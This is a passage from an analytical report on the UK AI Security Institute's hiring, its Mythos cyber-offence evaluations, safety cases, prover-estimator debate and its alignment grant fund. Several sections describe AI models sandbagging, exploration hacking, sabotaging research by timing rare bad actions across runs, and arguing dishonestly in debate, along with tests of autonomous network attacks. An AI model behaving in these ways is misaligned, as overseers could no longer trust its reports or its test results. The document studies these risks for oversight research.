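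His views have matched his position well enough to justify a little scepticism. In 2024, while recruiting for the institute, he argued that people should join it. By 2026 he was starting a nonprofit and argued that independent research matters more than he had thought. But he has kept recommending the employer he was leaving, and he volunteered that his earlier reasoning was wrong, though he didn't have to do either.

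### What Krueger and Christiano said

The University of Cambridge published its interview with Krueger, *How can AI safety research reduce the risks of AI?*, on 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit, while he was working with the Taskforce. In it he calls himself a research director at the Taskforce, which sounds more senior than the consultative role the government had announced. He says government involvement in evaluation is important because developers mostly test their own models. He also says that the science of evaluation is immature, and that the "window of opportunity" for international governance might not stay open.

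Krueger goes further in an undated Future of Life Institute profile, *David Krueger*, calling advanced AI an "unprecedented global coordination challenge". He writes that technical research may be important but is unlikely to be decisive. These views are close to Irving's and could easily make someone want to work for a government. But Krueger was describing why the problem matters to him and what governments should do about it. He did not say in either place that this was why he joined the Taskforce, or why he left it after six months.

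There is even less evidence of Christiano's reasons. The Commerce Department's announcement listed his duties and past achievements but not his motives. He had already launched a project to test companies' models, but someone with that background could have taken the job for many different reasons. Making a similar move in the same month as Irving doesn't show that he shared Irving's argument.

### What kept others away

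Hogarth wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report, in October 2023, that persuading leading AI researchers to join the British government was the "hardest challenge" in building the Taskforce. He explained that pay for machine learning researchers had "ballooned", and that the leading companies also offered prestige and a chance to learn. He said the Taskforce couldn't match their pay but could "compete on mission".

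Hogarth gave no salaries for either side. A later figure for the institute comes only from a copy of its advert on Jobs Radar, a job listings site. It puts most offers for research scientists and engineers between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, including a technical allowance on top of the base salary. The employer also makes a pension contribution of 28.97% of the base salary, excluding the allowance. The advert places the role outside the civil service's usual pay framework for digital and data specialists, so the government had already made an exception to its normal rules. The range may not cover research directors, and without a company's offer to compare it with, nobody can say how large a pay cut Irving or anyone else accepted.

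Access to models was another problem, at least at first. The Frontier AI Taskforce said in September 2023 that it wanted to give its researchers the same resources for safety work as they would have at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI, and that these companies had promised deep access to their models. At the end of October it was still working with them to secure that access. Some of the computing power had also only been promised, because the supercomputer that the Taskforce had helped to launch in Bristol did not exist yet. A researcher who joined that autumn had to trust that both would arrive. By February 2024, as Hogarth reported, the institute had begun testing models before release, so later recruits took less of a risk. But permission to test a model gives researchers much less access than a company's own staff have, and wouldn't satisfy someone whose research depends on training the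 largest models.

The Taskforce's recruits also came under civil service rules that can restrict which outside jobs officials take after they leave. These rules may have put off people who hoped to go back to a company, although Hogarth doesn't mention anyone who refused for this reason. In May 2024 the AI Security Institute announced an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit people there. Many researchers fear bureaucracy, but Irving found the institute less bureaucratic than DeepMind when he joined, mainly because it was small, and only somewhat more bureaucratic as it grew.

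Recruiting on mission rather than pay probably also affected which fields lost people. Someone who gives up pay and prestige to work on AI risk is likely to have cared about it already, and many such people were working on safety. The Taskforce's first recruits had worked at Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, all of them safety organisations. Higher salaries might have attracted more machine learning specialists from outside the safety field, whose moves would not have taken anyone away from alignment research.

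## What did the UK institute gain in staff, testing and policy?

In June 2023 Britain's science department had roughly 1,500 civil servants, only one of whom was a frontier AI researcher. By November 2026 the UK institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and ministers were citing its tests in letters to businesses. Irving contributed to these gains, but the institute had hired its first 23 researchers and begun testing unreleased models before he started.

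### From one researcher to more than a hundred

The early figures in this table come from Hogarth's progress reports, and the latest comes from the AI Security Institute's website.

| Date | Technical researchers | Combined years of frontier AI experience |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 |
| September 2023 | Not given | Over 50 |
| October 2023 | Not given | 150 |
| February 2024 | 23 | 168 (in January) |
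| May 2024 | Over 30 | Not given |
| November 2026 | Over 100 (all technical staff) | Not given |

In May 2026, The Star put the institute's total staff at roughly 100. By November the institute counted more than 100 technical staff alone, so either it had grown or the newspaper's figure left out some of the policy and operations teams.

At first, Hogarth judged progress by the team's combined years of frontier AI experience rather than by headcount. He called this the institute's "core KPI" (key performance indicator) and reported that it grew from 150 to 168 years between November 2023 and January 2024.

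The 168-year total is a poor measure of frontier AI experience, which Hogarth's reports don't define. If it covered only the 23 researchers, they averaged just over seven years each. Seven years earlier, nobody had yet published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, so the total probably included older machine learning research.

The total can also rise without hiring. Twenty-three researchers who stay in their jobs for three months add nearly six years between them, which would be about a third of the reported increase if the institute kept its records up to date.

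The measure also treats all years alike. Hogarth credited Irving with eight years in machine learning, so hiring him would raise the total from 168 to 176, as would hiring eight people with one year each. The eight might well write more test code than Irving, but none of them would have experience leading an alignment team. The total also doesn't show whether the researchers knew any biology or statistics, or whether their tests were good. The AI Security Institute's fourth progress report, in May 2024, was more informative because it gave a headcount and described the tests and software the institute had published.

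### Did famous recruits attract others?

Hogarth clearly expected the institute's experts to attract other researchers. In February 2024 he invited applications from any researcher who thought that "Chris, Geoffrey, Jade and Yarin" were experts they would love to work with. Of the four, only Geoffrey Irving was a senior alignment researcher. The vacancies included a head of engineering and team leaders for cyber security and analysing safeguards.

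The institute continued to use Irving's name in recruitment. An advert for its model transparency team, copied on Jobs Radar, listed Joseph Bloom as the team's leader and Irving as an adviser. In November 2026 the AI Security Institute's careers page still quoted Irving and Gal, both by then former leaders. But most of the page described other attractions, such as access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power, freedom from product pressure and opportunities to publish.

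The headcounts show no surge in hiring after Irving's appointment. The technical team grew by slightly under three people a month between June 2023 and February 2024, when Hogarth announced the appointment. It grew by at least two a month both from then until May 2024 and from May 2024 to November 2026. The later rates could be higher, since the institute gave only minimum figures. Budgets and office space may also have limited hiring, in which case Irving's fame would have improved the quality of applicants but not the number hired.

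Staff members' accounts of their choices don't settle the matter. According to TIME, Leung took a big pay cut when she left OpenAI and said the move was worth it for the chance to shape how AI is governed. She joined six months before Irving started, so he can't have attracted her. Davies, who leads the red team, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco, but The Star gives no reason. It reports that many of his colleagues gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages and that some called their time in government a "tour of duty", which suggests they came for the mission.

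Personal recommendations helped with recruitment. The Frontier AI Taskforce reported in October 2023 that Hogarth, on a trip to California that year, found that AI researchers there had been telling people they knew to join it. They were doing this before Irving had left DeepMind, and some of them may never have joined themselves. Irving's presence probably also attracted recruits, especially people who already knew his work. Many of those would have been alignment researchers, so hiring them would have taken more people from the field.

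### What Irving did as an adviser

In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving divides his technical advising into narrow and broad work. At first, roughly 80% was narrow work on safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use), and the other 20% ranged from the statistics of evaluations to timelines for AI progress. By the end, about 20% was narrow work on alignment, and the rest was spread across most of the institute's research teams, with a focus on catastrophic risk.

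These are his own rough estimates, and he doesn't list the decisions he influenced. But he names subjects where an evaluation can easily go wrong.

One is capability elicitation, getting a model to show the full extent of what it can do. A model may fail a test because it lacks the skill, or because the testers gave it a bad prompt, too few tools or too little time. If officials mistake poor testing for a lack of skill, they may think a dangerous model is safe. The institute was already working on this when Irving arrived. In May 2024, about a month after he started, it claimed that its software for letting models act on their own ranked among the top three on GAIA, a public test.

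Statistics matter because testing is expensive and testers often make only a few attempts. If a model succeeds in three attempts out of ten, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. An adviser who knows this can stop a minister from reading too much into a small difference between two models. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) lists new statistical methods for checking the reliability of evaluators among the institute's achievements, but doesn't attribute them to Irving or anyone else.

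Irving also advised on how quickly AI might improve and when particular abilities might appear. Officials need such estimates even to decide which tests to build, since a test can take months to develop and models may be too capable for it by the time it is ready.

Irving told TIME (*Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety*, 2025) that the science of evaluations was not strong enough to confidently rule out all risks, and that some of the necessary experiments could be done only inside the companies. He also said the institute tested for dangerous knowledge without giving secrets away by asking models about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. He explained that a model that can give detailed experimental advice on the first can do the same for the second.

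The only policy drafting Irving describes is his work on the Seoul Commitments in his first few days. Ilott and Leung write in *Our First Year* that 16 companies promised at the Seoul summit to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. Separately, 28 international partners agreed that, without appropriate safeguards, frontier models should not have certain capabilities, including helping with chemical and biological weapons and evading human oversight.

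Irving says only that he helped get the technical details right, not which words he changed, so the wording about oversight may not be his. The drafting must have been well advanced when he joined in April, since the summit took place in late May and the institute's staff had already been to Seoul twice by early February. Gal or Leung could presumably have checked the text without him, but he may have caught mistakes they would have missed. For example, a promise to test a model before "release" might not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

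Irving says he saw technical research inform important policy choices in many other cases, mostly behind the scenes. Besides Seoul, the only visible example he gives is the institute's work on Claude Mythos Preview, so readers have to take his word for the rest.

### The Mythos evaluation

By December 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models, up from 16 a year earlier. It had also moved from questioning chatbots to giving models long tasks to carry out on their own. This experience proved useful on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it kept from the public because the model could find and exploit security flaws. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it published its results six days later.

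The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, called capture the flag, a model has to find a weakness in a computer system and use it to retrieve hidden text. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

These tasks test one skill at a time, whereas a real attacker has to combine many. So the institute also built simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network, and attacking it takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimates that humans would need 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts, and it completed 22 on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

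Mythos failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer systems on the way, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment itself.

The institute acknowledged the limits of these tests. The testers had already given Mythos access to the network and told it to attack. Nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

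The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that the institute tested a newer version of the same model in May 2026. It finished The Last Ones in six out of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three out of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck. The first success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that the model had improved. The exact rate matters less to a defender than whether the attack works at all, because an attacker who succeeds 30% of the time and can try ten times without being stopped will almost certainly get in.

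### How officials used the results

Ministers acted quickly. In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders dated 15 April 2026, technology secretary Liz Kendall and security minister Dan Jarvis wrote that the institute had found Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had previously assessed. They asked companies to discuss cyber risk at their next board meeting, get a government-backed security certificate, and sign up for warnings from the National Cyber Security Centre.

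All of this was existing advice, as the ministers said. The evaluation, which came from a source that wasn't selling the model, added a reason to follow the advice immediately.

Kendall and Jarvis were less careful in their letter than the institute was in its own reports. They wrote that "frontier model capabilities" were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. The institute had measured something narrower, the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability, judged by how long they take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months.

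Tasks that double in length every 4.7 months become nearly six times longer in a year, compared with eight times longer if they double every four months. The ministers may have seen a newer estimate, as Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both later proved to be well above the February trend. But the institute warned that only six of its test tasks took experts eight hours or more, and that the two models might be exceptions rather than the start of a faster trend.

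Other bodies also responded to the results. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), a notice from the technology trade association, says the head of the National Cyber Security Centre published his own letter in the Financial Times at the same time. Natalie Black of Ofcom, the communications regulator, linked to the Mythos evaluation in a letter to operators of essential services. By May, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority were assessing the risks and planning to brief leading banks, insurers and exchanges, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). They may have been responding to Anthropic's announcement as much as to the institute's tests.

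Some people thought the alarm was exaggerated. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, they argued that GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos on a range of cyber tests, yet its launch led to no catastrophe. The institute's figures partly support them, since GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. This is a good argument against treating Mythos as unique, but a weaker one against the ministers' letter, which warned that other companies' models would follow.

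### Who made this possible?

The senior alignment researchers were not chiefly responsible for the institute's cyber testing. The institute had tracked AI's cyber abilities since 2023, and evaluations already made up most of its technical work when Irving arrived. Irving cites the Mythos results as an example of the institute's influence but doesn't claim credit for the work. He may well have advised the cyber team, as he was spending time with most of the research teams by then.

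The institute owed its access to models largely to politicians and officials, who negotiated it before Irving joined. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, obtained the first promises of access from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023. According to TIME, a small team in Downing Street then had to work out what the promises meant. The government asked for the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the companies refused. Officials dropped the request once they realised they could run their tests through a chat interface. They also feared that the companies would watch the tests and adjust their models to pass, so the companies agreed not to log the tests.

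The institute began testing unreleased models in the winter of 2023–24, when Irving was between jobs, Krueger was finishing his six months, and Gal was research director. The testing therefore probably didn't depend on having a senior alignment researcher in charge.

The institute's funding mattered a great deal: it started with £100 million, around ten times the budget of its American counterpart, and the government has since backed it with £360 million. It also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing power. Civil servants mattered too. The Frontier AI Taskforce gave a team of them much of the credit for its work in its first 11 weeks, and brought in Ollie Ilott, who had run the prime minister's domestic private office, to lead them as director. Engineers built Inspect, the institute's free software for running evaluations, which other governments and some leading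 AI developers now use. The institute's biggest study of AI persuasion, with more than 76,000 participants, was in Summerfield's field rather than Irving's.

Alignment researchers helped the institute from outside. One of the Taskforce's first partners was ARC Evals, which had begun inside Christiano's Alignment Research Center and later became METR. ARC Evals had already tested OpenAI and Anthropic models for those companies before the models were released. The British government could use that experience without hiring Christiano, who was then only a member of the Taskforce's advisory board.

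Irving was probably hardest to replace on dangers that come from the model itself rather than from a criminal using it. Beaumont reports that in 2025 the institute built tests for early signs of self-replication and experimented with ways to detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. Cyber security specialists would have had little reason to start on either. Irving wasn't the only source of ideas in this area, since the Taskforce had worked with Apollo Research on deceptive models before he came. But someone had to decide how much effort the institute should put into such problems when experts didn't agree that they were real, and few people in the government were as well qualified to make the case for working on them.

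## What alignment research was done inside the UK institute?

Irving kept doing alignment research after he joined the government. In 2024 and 2025 his name was on at least seven research papers and technical posts, most of them about safety cases or debate. The institute built an Alignment Team around him, which published its own research agenda, helped devise a new form of debate, and ran a grant fund of about £27 million. An independent laboratory could have produced nearly all of the theory, but there were better reasons for government to run the fund.

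### From tests to safety cases

The institute had focused on testing, but it started a Safety Case Team shortly after Irving arrived, as he recalls in *Reflections on AISI*. By October 2024 he was working mainly on safety cases for loss of control.

Engineers in safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI researchers borrowed the idea. Suppose a company wants to release a model that repairs software, and officials worry that criminals will use it to attack hospitals. A much simplified safety case would go like this:

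1. The company states exactly what it wants to show: "Releasing this model will not enable a serious attack on a hospital's computers."
2. It breaks this into smaller claims that would together establish the main one. One is that experts have identified every realistic way the model could help an attacker. Another is that the model is too weak to help in any of those ways.
3. It attaches evidence to each claim, such as a review by security specialists for the first and test results for the second.
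4. It lists "defeaters", possible facts that would undermine the evidence. The testers may have given the model poor instructions, or criminals may connect it to better tools than the testers did.
5. It answers each defeater, or leaves the gap where everyone can see it.

An official can't tell from test results alone whether a release is safe. In a safety case, the company must explain how it reasons from those results to a conclusion about safety, so an official who disagrees can point to the step she rejects.

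This example is an inability argument, since it depends on the model being too weak to do harm. Such arguments fail as models improve. Once Mythos had taken over a simulated company network, nobody could argue that it was too weak to attack a small, poorly defended one. In March 2024, soon after he left the institute, Krueger and three co-authors published a paper on what companies could argue instead: first that their controls would stop a model from doing harm, and later that the model could be trusted not to try. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that the institute's researchers built on these categories. They also helped to write a template for a cyber inability argument and a sketch of a control argument.

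The institute later split the Safety Case Team into several teams. The AI Security Institute now has a Safeguards Analysis team for misuse, and Control and Alignment teams for loss of control. Irving explains that the work depends on how distant and disputed a risk is. Companies already have safeguards against people who want help with biological weapons, so the institute can try to break them. Experts still disagree about whether loss of control is a plausible threat, and he calls alignment "subtler still". The Control team studies how to contain models that nobody trusts. It began by simulating defences and attacking them, because no company had such defences in place.

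*Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises this whole line of research for departing from the practice it borrowed. In older industries, engineers begin a safety case while designing a system and revise it for as long as the system is in use. AI researchers have mostly written arguments to justify deploying a model that already exists. The criticism fits the inability template well, because that argument starts with a finished model and its test results. It is less fair to the Alignment Team, whose main safety case begins with how a company should train the model.

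### The Alignment Team's agenda

In May 2025 UK AISI published a research agenda for its Alignment Team. The agenda was based on the view that no known technical method would reliably prevent loss of control once AI passed human level. The team planned to turn proposed alignment methods into sketches of safety cases, leaving gaps where evidence was missing. It would then find and fund researchers who could fill those gaps, including people in fields such as theoretical computer science who had never worked on alignment.

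The team thought alignment researchers often choose problems that are elegant or easy to run experiments on, because it is hard to see which problems matter most. A sketch shows what depends on what, and it lets people work in parallel because someone can solve one subproblem without understanding the whole argument. The team estimated that the problems it already knew about were enough for ten times as many theorists to work on alignment.

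The agenda focused on honesty. People could ask an honest system whether a plan would cause harm, while a deceptive system can hide whatever its supervisors most need to know. Honesty is also easier to define than good behaviour in general.

The team wanted to support claims about honesty with what it called asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process will produce the desired behaviour given enough resources, such as training time and good human data. Such a guarantee is only as useful as the evidence that real training comes close to those conditions. The team chose this approach as a compromise between testing today's models, which may reveal little about much stronger ones, and fully proving that a particular neural network is safe, which may never be feasible.

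One subproblem is to find the situations in which a model would behave differently than it does in training. Another is how to handle human judges who make consistent mistakes. The team proposed assuming that people are wrong about some small, unknown share of questions, then checking whether mistakes on those questions could reverse the final answer. If they could, the system should report that it is uncertain.

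One reader of the agenda on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, did not expect debate to work but was glad that it had led the team to subproblems that would be useful to solve anyway. This is a strength of the plan, because solving the problem of consistent human mistakes would help with almost any method that trains a model on people's judgements.

### Debate and the hidden flaw

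The team began with debate, which Irving had proposed in 2018 with Christiano and Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it with an example from programming. One model writes a large change to a program and a second model looks for mistakes. The second model claims that a function gives the wrong result, and the first defends the function line by line. The second picks out one line, which uses a library of ready-made code, and claims that the library doesn't work as the first model has described. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company has a different version installed.

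At this point a human judge can check which version the company has without reading the rest of the program. The winner of the debate gets a reward, so if this kind of questioning usually exposes lies, training will favour honest answers, even on tasks too long or difficult for the judge.

In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a judge with little computing power could in principle use debate to settle questions far beyond her own ability. But they assumed the debaters had unlimited computing power, so the honest one could always find the flaw in a false argument. Real models can't always do this, which causes the problem of obfuscated arguments that Barnes found in her experiments at OpenAI.

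Suppose a dishonest model argues for a false conclusion in 100 steps. Exactly one step is false, and the conclusion depends on all of them. The judge has time to check one step. The honest opponent is sure that the conclusion is wrong but doesn't know which step is false, so it picks one at random for the judge to check. This exposes the flaw 1% of the time, so over 1,000 debates, training would reward the false argument about 990 times.

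The judge could expose the flaw half the time by checking 50 steps. But in a long debate, each step may depend on 100 smaller ones, so the flaw could be in any of 10,000 places after two rounds and any of a million after three. She also can't reject every argument that the opponent vaguely distrusts, because a dishonest opponent could then defeat any sound argument by claiming that it must have a flaw somewhere.

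Even when both debaters know that an argument is false, they may be unable to locate the error. For example, a dishonest debater might claim that a huge number is prime when it is actually the product of two secret primes. He divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and asserts, for each range, that it contains no factor. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so at least one of his assertions must be false. But to identify which one, his opponent would have to find a factor. This is too hard for existing computers, and a widely used form of encryption is secure only because of that difficulty.

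Irving had worked on this problem at DeepMind. There, he, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras published a version of debate that avoids it by requiring the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form a human could judge. In the programming example, the first model would have to document why every part of its code works. This requirement removes much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

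### What prover-estimator debate changes

The same three researchers published prover-estimator debate in June 2025, when Irving was at the institute and the other two were still at DeepMind. The critic only has to estimate how likely each part of an argument is to be true, whereas in older forms of debate it had to find the flaw. The model making the argument then has to find a mistake in those estimates. If neither can find anything, the critic wins.

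The prover, a model the paper calls Alice, makes the argument, and the estimator, Bob, is the critic. Alice answers a question and breaks her answer into smaller claims. Bob gives the probability that each claim is true. Alice picks one claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She then breaks that claim down, and they repeat the process until they reach a claim small enough for a human to judge. Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she was right about its direction, and loses points if she was wrong.

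In the false argument with 100 steps, Bob doesn't know where the flaw is, so he says that exactly one step is false and that each has a 99% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either. If she picks a step at random and says that Bob's 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 points in the 99 cases out of 100 where the step is true, and loses 0.99 points in the one case where it is false. Her average gain is zero, so she no longer benefits from making the false argument.

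The change creates a problem when all 100 steps are true. A dishonest Bob can still claim that one of them is false and give each a 99% chance of being true. Alice can now safely say that his estimate is too low, but she gains only 0.01 points. An honest argument scores barely more than a dishonest one, so the rewards can't reliably distinguish them.

An argument that draws on many separate pieces of evidence does much better. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies have found effective. If there are 60 studies, 40 are positive, and Bob must overturn ten of those to deny Alice's claim that most studies support the drug. If he doubts all 40 equally, he must give each a 25% chance of being wrong. Alice can pick any of them, say that Bob rates it too low, and gain 0.25 points, which is 25 times what she could gain from the delicate argument.

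The paper calls this property stability and measures it with a number, ρ. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of changing when each smaller claim has at most an ε probability of being wrong. For the drug, ρ is 4, because a 25% chance of error in each positive study is enough to overturn the conclusion with certainty. For the chain of 100 steps, ρ is 100. The smaller ρ is, the faster training on the debates can progress. If each claim divides into ten smaller ones, three times over, picking claims at random might take around 1,000 debates to catch one flaw. With a ρ of 4, the new method needs about 64 debates to get a useful signal.

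Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. An honest Alice with a stable argument can expect to win against any Bob, however powerful. And for any dishonest Alice, there is a Bob with comparable computing power who can beat her on average, even if her argument is unstable and nobody can find the flaw. The second result matters more for safety. The method tends to reject unstable arguments, so people lose some true answers but don't end up rewarding false ones.

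From these results they show that training would lead Alice to answer nearly all questions correctly, provided that:

- Alice can answer every smaller question that her argument raises;
- her argument is stable;
- the human judge is right about the final claim;
- training reaches an equilibrium, a point at which neither model could do noticeably better by changing its strategy.

These conditions are demanding. For the theorem to guarantee 95% accuracy when ρ is 4 and claims divide three times, the first two must each hold for all but about four in every 100,000 questions. Real training might work under looser conditions, but the proof doesn't cover them.

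The claim about comparable computing power also needs qualification. In the proof, the upper limit on Bob's extra work grows eightfold with every claim that Alice adds at a given level. With ten claims, that factor alone is about a billion, so the result is meaningful only if she divides each claim into a few parts. Bob may need far less than this limit. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Its procedure for constructing him requires the correct answers at every step, and debate is needed only when those answers are unavailable.

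The 2025 version also contained an error in its main theorem, caused by the way the paper defined stability. Lijie Chen of Berkeley, and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of the University of Texas at Austin, found and corrected the error, and they are co-authors of the revised paper of July 2026. The original authors deserve credit for work that outsiders were able and willing to check, but the institute's best-known piece of alignment theory relied on a faulty proof for up to a year.

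The paper reports no experiments with language models, and today's models may not be good enough for an informative one. Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that their back-and-forth arguments fall apart after a few turns. He also said in that interview that obfuscated arguments still have no good solution, which suggests he regards prover-estimator debate as partial progress. That seems right, because the method replaces an open-ended worry about flaws that nobody can find with the narrower question of which real arguments are stable, which researchers can investigate.

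### A safety case with holes in it

The team used debate in its most complete safety case. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI company that uses a slightly superhuman model to do AI research, including work on alignment. The model works in a data centre with no outside connection. It might run for 12 hours on a problem that would take a person one or two weeks, and send back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. A second copy of the model can discuss research with staff but can't run any code.

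The danger is that the model sabotages the research, for instance by faking results that make an unsafe method look safe. So the main claim, which four others support, is that the model won't cause an unacceptable outcome, although it may be capable of causing one.

| Claim | Main support | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the model to play the debate game about as well as possible | A proof that efficient players exist, and signs that further training brings little improvement | That the model hasn't deliberately avoided some good strategies |
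| A model that plays this well gives wrong answers only rarely | A proof that debate gives the same results as a complete examination of the argument | That real research questions are stable, and that human judges don't make consistent mistakes |
| The model doesn't become less honest once the company is using it | Continued training on the model's real work | That the company retrains often enough to catch any change |
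| A model that is wrong this rarely can't cause a disaster | Isolation, resets and repeated checks on each paper | How many bad actions sabotage would take, and that separate runs can't combine their efforts |

The biggest weakness is in the first claim. Training can only strengthen behaviour that a model tries out. A model could hide some of its abilities by never using a certain good counterargument, so that training never rewards that argument. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues admit they don't know how to rule it out. They suggest several approaches, such as training one debater further while the other stays fixed. If the fixed debater's score doesn't drop much, it probably wasn't holding back.

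The second claim has to be argued indirectly, because nobody can check superhuman answers directly. The team imagines a vast debate that follows every argument and counterargument to the end, with a human judging each final point. Such a debate would be too large to run, but it would presumably get most questions right. If real debate reliably gives the same answers, it should also get most questions right. Prover-estimator debate was meant to prove that the answers match.

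Yet even the vast debate could be wrong. A dishonest model might use a word in one sense in one part of the argument and in another sense elsewhere, and judges who each see only one small point would miss the switch. People also know some truths from experience that they can't easily argue for step by step. A good researcher's sense of which project is promising may be one of them, which matters here because the model's job is to do research.

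The third and fourth claims work only in what the team calls a low-stakes setting, where a few mistakes can't do much damage. Suppose the model takes 1,000 actions in each run, 0.1% of them are bad on average, and sabotage takes 20 bad actions in a single run. The model could average one bad action per run and still commit sabotage, by taking none in 19 runs and 20 in the next. The team warns in its agenda that the worst case is a model that can choose when to fail. Resetting the data centre makes it harder for the model to plan across runs, though Buhl and colleagues accept that copies of the same model might settle on the same plan without communicating.

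They conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques", and the existing experiments don't do much to change that. Debate has helped judges reach the right answer when the debaters had information the judge lacked, such as a text she hadn't read. So far it hasn't helped when the judge could see as much as the debaters, a situation closer to supervising a model that is cleverer than its judge.

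The sketch is therefore of little use yet to a company deciding whether to deploy a model. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, published in October 2026, found no documented case of a leading company using in production the kind of scalable oversight protocols the sketch relies on. The sketch has been more useful as a research plan. It became the basis for the alignment part of the institute's research agenda, and its gaps were the kind of problem the team wanted to pay other people to solve.

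### The Alignment Project

The institute launched a fund for this purpose, the Alignment Project, on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. That was a large sum for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* puts 2024 spending on technical alignment and oversight projects by Open Philanthropy, the biggest philanthropic funder of such work, at about $12 million. The fund was much smaller than Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by ARIA, a British government agency for ambitious research.

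More money arrived before the first grants went out. On 20 February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the total at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Resolution, the nonprofit that Irving and others from the team founded that year, calls it a £30 million project, which may be rounding up.

The backers included the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, two British research funders, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and several philanthropic and private funds. OpenAI gave $7.5 million, about a fifth of the total. It argued in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that outside researchers should explore ideas that don't fit any one company's plans, in case today's main methods stop working as AI improves. This is close to Irving's view of what independent research is for.

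Companies that fund research into the risks of their own products may influence which work gets supported. OpenAI said that its money had no influence on which projects received grants. This is believable for the first round, because experts had already reviewed the proposals before OpenAI's contribution allowed the fund to support more of them. But a fund hoping for another large donation might still hesitate to support work that embarrassed its donors.

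UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at most 7.5% of the total. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and averaged £450,000 if the whole £27 million went to those 60 projects. According to UK AISI's published timetable, shortlisted applicants, including those who received no grant, spent four weeks improving their proposals with a research sponsor.

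UK AISI wanted to bring new people into the field. Its call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, appealed to researchers who "may have never considered this topic before". When the institute announced the grants, it did not say how many recipients were new to alignment, and there seems to be no published count. It described three of the grants. One went to LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded to build safer AI. Another went to the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and information shape incentives. The third went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford, for a training method whose results should be easier to predict. The institute picked these three to show the fund's range, so they can't be used to estimate how many of the other 57 went to newcomers.

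Whether the recipients were new to alignment matters a great deal in judging the fund. Supporting an established alignment researcher may add little if another funder would have paid for the work. A grant that persuades an economist to spend two years on alignment brings someone new into the field, although she will need time to learn which ideas have already failed.

UK AISI acknowledged in the research agenda for the fund that many of the alignment questions were about scalable oversight and debate because its staff and collaborators had worked on those topics. It welcomed other ideas, and the three projects it described suggest that it meant it. Irving's presence probably made a difference, since a different research director might have included far less about debate or might not have proposed an alignment fund at all.

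In February 2026 UK AISI promised to open a second round of the fund that summer. By August it had announced on the project's website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it still expected to offer other academic grants.

### What needed a government home?

The work on prover-estimator debate did not need a government institute, because it used no secret information, unreleased models or official powers. Two of its three original authors worked at DeepMind, and the people who repaired the proof were at universities. Irving could presumably have written much the same paper if he had stayed at DeepMind, where his co-authors kept working on debate. His move to government seems to have done this line of research little harm, but the government can't claim much credit for it either.

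The agenda and the debate sketch could also have been written elsewhere. One of the sketch's four authors was also at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, and another was at New York University. Several members of the team went on to pursue the same research outside government, at Resolution, in 2026. Until then, though, someone had to employ them. Irving thinks that companies do hardly any alignment theory. His DeepMind co-authors are an exception, but a company might not have paid a whole team to list the holes in a method it had no immediate plans to use. A well-funded nonprofit might have, but Resolution's founders wrote in 2026 that no large organisation devoted to alignment theory existed yet.

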